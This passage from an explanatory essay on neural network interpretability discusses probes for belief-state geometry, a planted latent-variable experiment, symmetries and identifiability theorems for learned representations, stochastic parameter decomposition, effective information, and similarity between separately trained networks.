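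A model trained on ordinary text can be tested against a known target by giving it the output of a known process to read. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) did this with Qwen 3.5 9B, using several processes, including Mess3, with various settings. The model has to infer the process from the sequence. Linear probes trained on positions from the first 5,000 tokens had $R^2$ values ranging from 0.06 to 0.97 within the first 250 tokens. According to the paper, the geometry is visibly weaker in this early part, where the model's predictions are still poor.

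We would expect that pattern if the beliefs depend on learning the process. But each score comes from the best-fitting layer, which ranged from layer 2 to layer 30, and choosing the best of many layers raises the score. Probes can also do well on untrained networks, so the higher scores need a baseline before we can interpret them.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) built a known process into the text. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations along one of eight SAE directions. A hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, set the direction for each token. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of keeping its value and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

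He could still calculate the ideal belief, because he knew the rules for the variable and could use Gemma to compute how likely each token was under each of the eight directions. He fitted linear probes to predict this belief from the new model's activations, and did the same for control models.

| Model trained on | Probe $R^2$ | Correct value of the variable identified |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
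| Text where the variable jumps to any other value | 0.41 | 52% |
| *Ideal observer* | | 76% |

A further control, trained on text without any hidden variable, had a low $R^2$, so the first two models had learned to detect the planted variable from ordinary-looking sentences. But a model trained without the ring reached an $R^2$ of 0.41, so most of the 0.49 doesn't depend on learning the ring. After enough tokens, that model can detect which direction is influencing the text. Only the remaining 0.08 is evidence of a belief that uses the rules by which the variable moves.

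To check this interpretation, Jerpelea compared the two models only on the part of each document before the variable first changed, where the ring does not help. The difference between them disappeared, as expected.

He also asked whether the model arranges the eight values themselves in a ring. At first they seemed to form one, but he recognised that averaging activations over all tokens could produce a ring even if the model had not stored one. Shortly after the variable moves, the activations may still carry traces of its previous value, which is always a neighbour, so averaging would pull neighbouring values together. When he used only the part of each document before the first change, the obvious ring disappeared.

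A more sensitive test still found a circle. Jerpelea measured how well a circle fitted the eight averages for each of the 2,520 possible orders of the values. The true order fitted best, while in both controls it ranked near the middle. This ranking would be very unlikely by chance, but the effect is modest. With the true order, the circle explained 38% of the variance between the averages, compared with a mean of $2/7$, or about 29%, over all possible orders.

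The hardest option is to search a pretrained model without knowing in advance what process generated its data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups SAE latents that seem to share a subspace, then looks for a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) in each group. The corners would be hidden states, and a point inside would be a belief. The paper first checks that the method works on a small network whose beliefs are known.

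A good fit isn't enough here, because points can fill a triangle for other reasons. For example, several narrow latents that divide up one quantity can look like a simplex. The paper therefore compares a point's position in the simplex with the best single latent. If that latent alone contains all the information that helps with prediction, there is no need to suppose that the model holds a belief. The paper also edits the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly.

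Only one group of latents had support from both prediction and intervention, and even its corners are hypotheses about what the model distinguishes. With Mess3, the theory fixed the position of every point before anyone looked at the network, but in this search the analyst fits the simplex first and then has to work out what its corners mean.

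## Can the network itself decide between descriptions?

Several proposals try to settle the analyst's choice of description using facts about the network, such as which changes leave its behaviour unchanged and how its later layers use the outputs of earlier ones.

### Changes that make no difference

Suppose we multiply all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Its activation becomes ten times larger, but its contribution to the next layer stays the same. This works for any positive factor $c$:

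$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w^\top x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, mention a second symmetry. If two neurons in a hidden layer trade places and take their connections with them, the parameters change but the function doesn't. We can also rotate the residual stream, provided we rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. (This assumes that the rescaling step only divides by the vector's length.)

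Attention allows more freedom. A head compares a query from one position with a key from another, and the score depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. We can therefore recode the queries with any invertible matrix without changing the score, as long as we recode the keys to compensate. Many models build position into the comparison, which reduces this freedom. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write the product for such a model as $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. Only recodings that commute with all these rotations leave the scores unchanged.

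| Change | What survives | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Which inputs activate it, and the effect of setting it to zero or to its value from another run | The size of its activation, and the effect of setting it to 3 |
| Swapping two units | Everything except their positions in the list | "Unit 7 detects questions" |
| Rotating the residual stream | Lengths, angles and the variance along each direction | The values of individual coordinates |
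| Recoding queries and keys together | Attention scores | Angles between queries |

Some methods respect these symmetries better than others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a rotated residual stream can do exactly as well by rotating its dictionary, and its latents stay the same. If we instead multiply one ReLU unit's output by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. But errors in reconstructing that unit now count a hundred times as much in the SAE's training loss, so the SAE may learn a different dictionary.

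We can use a symmetry to show that a claim about a network depends on an arbitrary detail, but not to decide between claims that remain true under it. For example, if a nonlinear alignment map matches an algorithm to a network, we can adjust the map to undo a rescaling of the network, and it will match the same algorithm to the rescaled network just as well.

### What identical predictions guarantee

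Two networks can make the same predictions without being related by any of these simple changes. Roeder and colleagues prove that their final representations must still be closely related. Their theorem covers models that give output $y$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the vector that the output step reads after the text $x$, and $g(y)$ is the vector for token $y$. Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives every output the same probability after every input. If we take the ratio of the probabilities of two outputs, $a$ and $b$, the sums cancel, and the logarithm gives

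$$\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x)$$

This equation relates the two representations along one direction. If they have $M$ dimensions, we need $M$ such equations. We choose $M$ pairs of outputs and make the differences $g(a)-g(b)$ the columns of a matrix $L$, and the corresponding differences for the second model the columns of $L'$. Then

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x) = A f(x)$$

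The matrices contain only output vectors, so the same $A$ works for every input. The last step requires $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. There must be at least $M+1$ outputs whose vectors differ in $M$ independent directions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it should meet the condition easily.

The theorem does not fix the angles between representations or how many coordinates each one uses. Suppose $f(x)$ is (1, 0) for one text and (0, 1) for another. We can replace each representation $(u_1, u_2)$ with $(u_1 + u_2, u_2)$ and each output vector $(g_1, g_2)$ with $(g_1, g_2 - g_1)$. Every product $f(x)^\top g(y)$ stays the same, and so does every prediction. The two representations are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the angle between them has shrunk from 90° to 45°, and the second text uses two coordinates instead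 of one.

Behaviour therefore doesn't determine angles or sparse axes, even in the last layer. An analyst who says that two concepts are perpendicular, or that a text activates only a few features, needs other evidence that these facts matter to the network's computation. Behaviour does determine whether a linear probe can recover a variable from this layer, because the probe can compensate for $A$. $A$ also maps triangles to triangles and midpoints to midpoints.

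The theorem doesn't constrain how a network computes $f$ either. The two models can have different architectures and different numbers of layers, so they can match perfectly in $f$ while using different algorithms to compute it.

### The part that the output step reads

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to models that don't meet the diversity condition and to pairs of models with different numbers of dimensions. They separate the part of $f(x)$ that affects the predictions from the part that doesn't. If two models make identical predictions, the part that affects them has the same number of dimensions in both models and is linearly related between them. The other part can differ between them in any way, even nonlinearly.

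Some linear properties then depend only on the model's behaviour. Suppose we can use a linear function of $f$ for a piece of text to compute the odds that the model would answer "yes" rather than "no" if we appended "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues prove that if the directions involved lie in the part that affects predictions, either every model with the same predictions has this property or none does.

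The step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the part of the vectors that affects the model's predictions, the steps are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one pair of words are proportional to the log-odds of the other in every context. Parallel steps of this kind therefore reflect a regularity in what the model predicts. Marconato and colleagues point out that meaningless strings could have the same relationship, so the regularity need not involve meaning.

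This result also applies to the fractal that Shai, Marzen and colleagues found. Mess3 has three tokens, so its output step depends on only two directions in a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Those two directions carry differences between log-probabilities, but the beliefs are linear in the probabilities, so an exact linear encoding of the beliefs must also use other dimensions. Another network could make identical predictions without that encoding, so the linear form of the fractal is a fact about the trained network that its predictions don't determine.

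### Predictions that are nearly identical

In practice, no two trained networks make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have dissimilar representations even when their predictions are close in KL divergence, the quantity that standard training reduces.

In the first model, the output vectors point in different directions from the centre of a circle, and each input's representation lies near the vector for its most likely output. The second model has the outputs in a different order around the circle, with each cluster of inputs moved along with its output. The two models agree about the most likely answer and differ mainly in how they rank the wrong ones. If the output vectors get longer while the representations stay fixed, both models become more confident,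 and their disagreement about wrong answers hardly affects the KL divergence.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The mean canonical correlation is 1 when two representations are exact linear transformations of each other. Here it stays near zero even as the predictions become almost indistinguishable.

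Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged clusters in real image classifiers. In one training run, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.13, larger than any value in the table, so their predictions were not nearly identical. The models also had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, but weaker evidence about networks that make nearly identical predictions.

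A stricter comparison of predictions restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' *logits*, the raw scores $u(x)$ from which they compute probabilities:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\, \|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2$$

They prove that a small enough distance forces the canonical correlation to be high. If every output has a probability of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is less than 1/3, the KL divergence also limits this distance:

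$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be tiny for the result to be informative.

The difference affects networks that learn by imitation. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to copy a teacher on images with labelled attributes. A student that matched the teacher's logits kept the attributes linearly separable, but one that minimised the KL divergence did not. Behaviour can therefore determine the last layer's geometry, either exactly or approximately, but only if we count the relative odds of answers the model almost never gives.

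### Recodings that later layers could carry out

These theorems work because we know exactly what reads $f(x)$. The 2025 paper describes extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. Some restriction is certainly necessary there, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows that any one-to-one recoding of a system's variables gives an exact translation of the system, as long as we recode the interventions too.

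One natural restriction is to allow only recodings that the network's own later layers could carry out. Circuit $M^*$ would then not implement $M$, as intuition suggests, because the recoding compares $D_1$ with $D_2$ and nothing later in $M^*$ does.

The restriction also helps with dormant pathways. An analyst could no longer claim that the three-unit network stores $x$ in the coordinate along the diagonal, because nothing reads that coordinate.

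In a real transformer, however, the later layers can read a great deal. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues study has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each attention head forms its queries from at most 128 directions, but the six heads in a layer can together cover all 768. The next MLP has 3,072 units, each with its own reading direction. Allowing only what a layer can read in one linear step therefore rules out nonlinear recodings but hardly any directions.

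We also have to decide how many steps of later computation a recoding may use. A later block in Othello-GPT could compute a disc's colour by multiplying "mine" by whose turn it is. Late in the network, few layers remain, so few recodings are allowed. Near the input, the remaining layers can compute almost everything the network computes, including the final answer. Which recodings are allowed therefore depends on depth, which is a fact about the network, and on how many of the remaining layers the analyst counts as one act of reading.

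A tighter rule would consider what the later layers do read, and on which inputs. That requires us to examine the weights.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

If training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, perhaps we should look for them there. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes this argument for *parameter decomposition*, which splits the weights into parts and tries to identify which ones the network needs on each input. Older methods such as singular value decomposition also split weight matrices, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that their parts may add up to the original network without being simple, and that the network may need many of them on any one input.

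Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can describe computations in superposition.

A second network learns to predict the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so less important subcomponents can be weakened more, and checks whether the output stays the same. Training pushes the importances towards zero, so a subcomponent should keep a high value only if weakening it would change the output.

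Weakening the subcomponents in random combinations is a demanding test. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an analyst who tried only that would call both unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the score, so both must count as important under this method.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered them. The 2026 work scales the method up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

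The method used only about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available to it, and about 205 of these mattered at any one position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the number available from half to four times the original. By a stricter count, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active every time. When they ran the same comparison on *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of active latents grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The subcomponent result is encouraging because the analyst's choice of size had little effect on the number active, but a stable count doesn't by itself show that every run finds the same subcomponents.

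The decomposition's subcomponents can also span several of the units that analysts usually start from, such as attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. A conventional analysis would instead start from a head in the model's second attention layer that attends mostly to the previous token, and would attribute the behaviour to that head.

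Four of the five terms in the training loss depend only on the network's outputs and the importances, so they don't change when we rescale a unit or rotate the residual stream. This avoids some of the arbitrariness of an SAE's reconstruction error. But the analyst still has to weight the five terms, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their choice of terms is optimal. They also assume that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, which plays the same role as the assumption of sparse features in an SAE.

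The inputs matter too, as a layer that simply copies two numbers shows. Its weight matrix is the identity, which we can split into two subcomponents that copy along the axes or two that copy along the diagonals:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

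If every input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one subcomponent at a time and the second needs both. If the inputs lie along the diagonals, the second split is better. If they come equally from all directions, neither has an advantage. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the method divides a network together with a set of inputs.

Keeping only the important subcomponents also makes the reconstructed model less accurate. With all subcomponents switched on, its loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones, the loss is 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached that loss after 8% to 12% of its training, so a description that uses 205 subcomponents at a time leaves out much of what the model learned later.

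The method is also not fully robust to an adversary that searches for harmful removals. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, even though the adversary could weaken only subcomponents that the method rated less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but then someone has to decide how much robustness is enough. They call components that meet all the requirements strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, and add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

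### Effective information and the choice of weights

Parameter decomposition looks for the right parts but not for the right level of detail. For that, Ma and Kanai point to criteria such as *effective information*. To calculate it, we set a system to one of its states at random, with equal probability for each, let it take one step, and measure the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows:

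$$EI = H(\text{next}) - H(\text{next} \mid \text{present})$$

The best grain is then the one with the highest value. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three with equal probability. The fourth state always stays where it is. If we set each state with probability 1/4, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. The uncertainty that remains once we know the present state is $\log_2 3$ bits for the first three states and zero for the fourth:

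$$EI = 2 - \tfrac34 \log_2 3 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

If we merge the first three states into one, the system has two states and always stays in the state it is in. If we set it to each state with probability 1/2, the present state determines the next one, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this criterion, the coarse description is better.

But the two calculations use different interventions. Setting the merged state half the time amounts to setting each of its three members with probability 1/6. If we use those weights in the fine-grained calculation, the next state has an entropy of about 1.79 bits. Knowing the present state reduces this to about 0.79 bits, so the difference is again 1 bit.

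| Description | Probability of setting each state | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Two states | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Two states | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |

The coarse description scores higher only if we compare the first row with the last. When both descriptions use the same interventions, they tie. With everything else fixed, merging states can discard information but never add it, so no coarse description can score higher that way. It can score higher only because "equal probability for every state" gives a different distribution over interventions at each grain.

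Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who developed effective information as a way to choose the grain, defends the uniform distribution by comparing it to a randomised experiment. If we set every state equally often, the result depends on the system's mechanism and not on which states were most common in its past. He also compares a coarse description to a code that makes better use of a communication channel. In our example, no weighting of the states can give more than 1 bit at either grain, and the coarse description reaches this limit with equal weighting.

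This is a good reason not to use the frequencies we happen to observe, but it doesn't determine which list of states to treat equally. Suppose closer measurement shows that the fourth state is three states that also move uniformly among themselves. The system now has six fine states, and equal weights give $\log_2 6 - \log_2 3 = 1$ bit. The coarse description has lost its advantage, although the first three states haven't changed.

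The problem is worse for a neural network, whose activations are effectively continuous. A distribution that is uniform over a unit's activation isn't uniform over the activation's square, so the analyst must choose which quantity to use. Since a ReLU unit has no upper limit, the analyst must also choose a range. Sampling activations uniformly would also put the network into many states that no real input produces, which could be as misleading as zeroing the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's experiments.

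### Networks trained separately

Agreement between independently trained networks might show that a structure isn't an accident of one training run or one analyst's settings. There is some evidence of such agreement. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of models and found that their representations came closer to being linear recodings of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, using twenty random seeds for each width. Wider networks were more similar to each other in both their predictions and their representations. Nielsen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which representations seemed robust to changes in architecture, training data and loss function.

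How similar two networks are depends on which differences we ignore. Canonical correlation ignores every invertible linear recoding, so it would give a perfect score to the pair of representations whose angle changed from 90° to 45°. Some researchers have argued that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations and reflections, partly because the relative sizes of activations matter to later tasks. The same pair would differ under such a measure.

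The identifiability theorem partly explains why networks agree in the last layer. If two networks predict text in the same way, down to the relative odds of unlikely words, and their outputs are varied enough, their representations in that layer must be linearly related. A linear relation there is therefore evidence that the networks learned the same predictions, though they might have arrived at them in different ways.

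Near the input, networks can agree because they receive the same data. Suppose two untrained networks multiply the same input $x$ by random invertible matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Their activations are perfectly related, because

$$W_2 x = (W_2 W_1^{-1})\, W_1 x$$

Neither has learned anything. Real layers are nonlinear, which weakens the relation, but comparing trained networks still requires untrained networks as a baseline.

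The method of analysis can also produce agreement. If we train SAEs on two random networks that read the same text, both dictionaries may contain a latent for "Stark" because both SAEs pick up the same rare token. If analysts test several networks only for an Othello board, the board is the only shared variable they can find. Conversely, SAEs trained on a single network from different seeds find different features, so disagreement between two dictionaries doesn't show that the networks differ.

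Similarity between networks in the middle layers is harder to explain away, because no theorem requires it and the raw input has less influence there. It would be stronger evidence if untrained copies lacked it and networks trained on different text still had it. Even then, the shared structure might reflect something common to the texts, such as grammar, that any good predictor has to track. That would be a reason to expect the structure in other language models, but we would still have to intervene on each one to learn whether it uses the structure in the same way.
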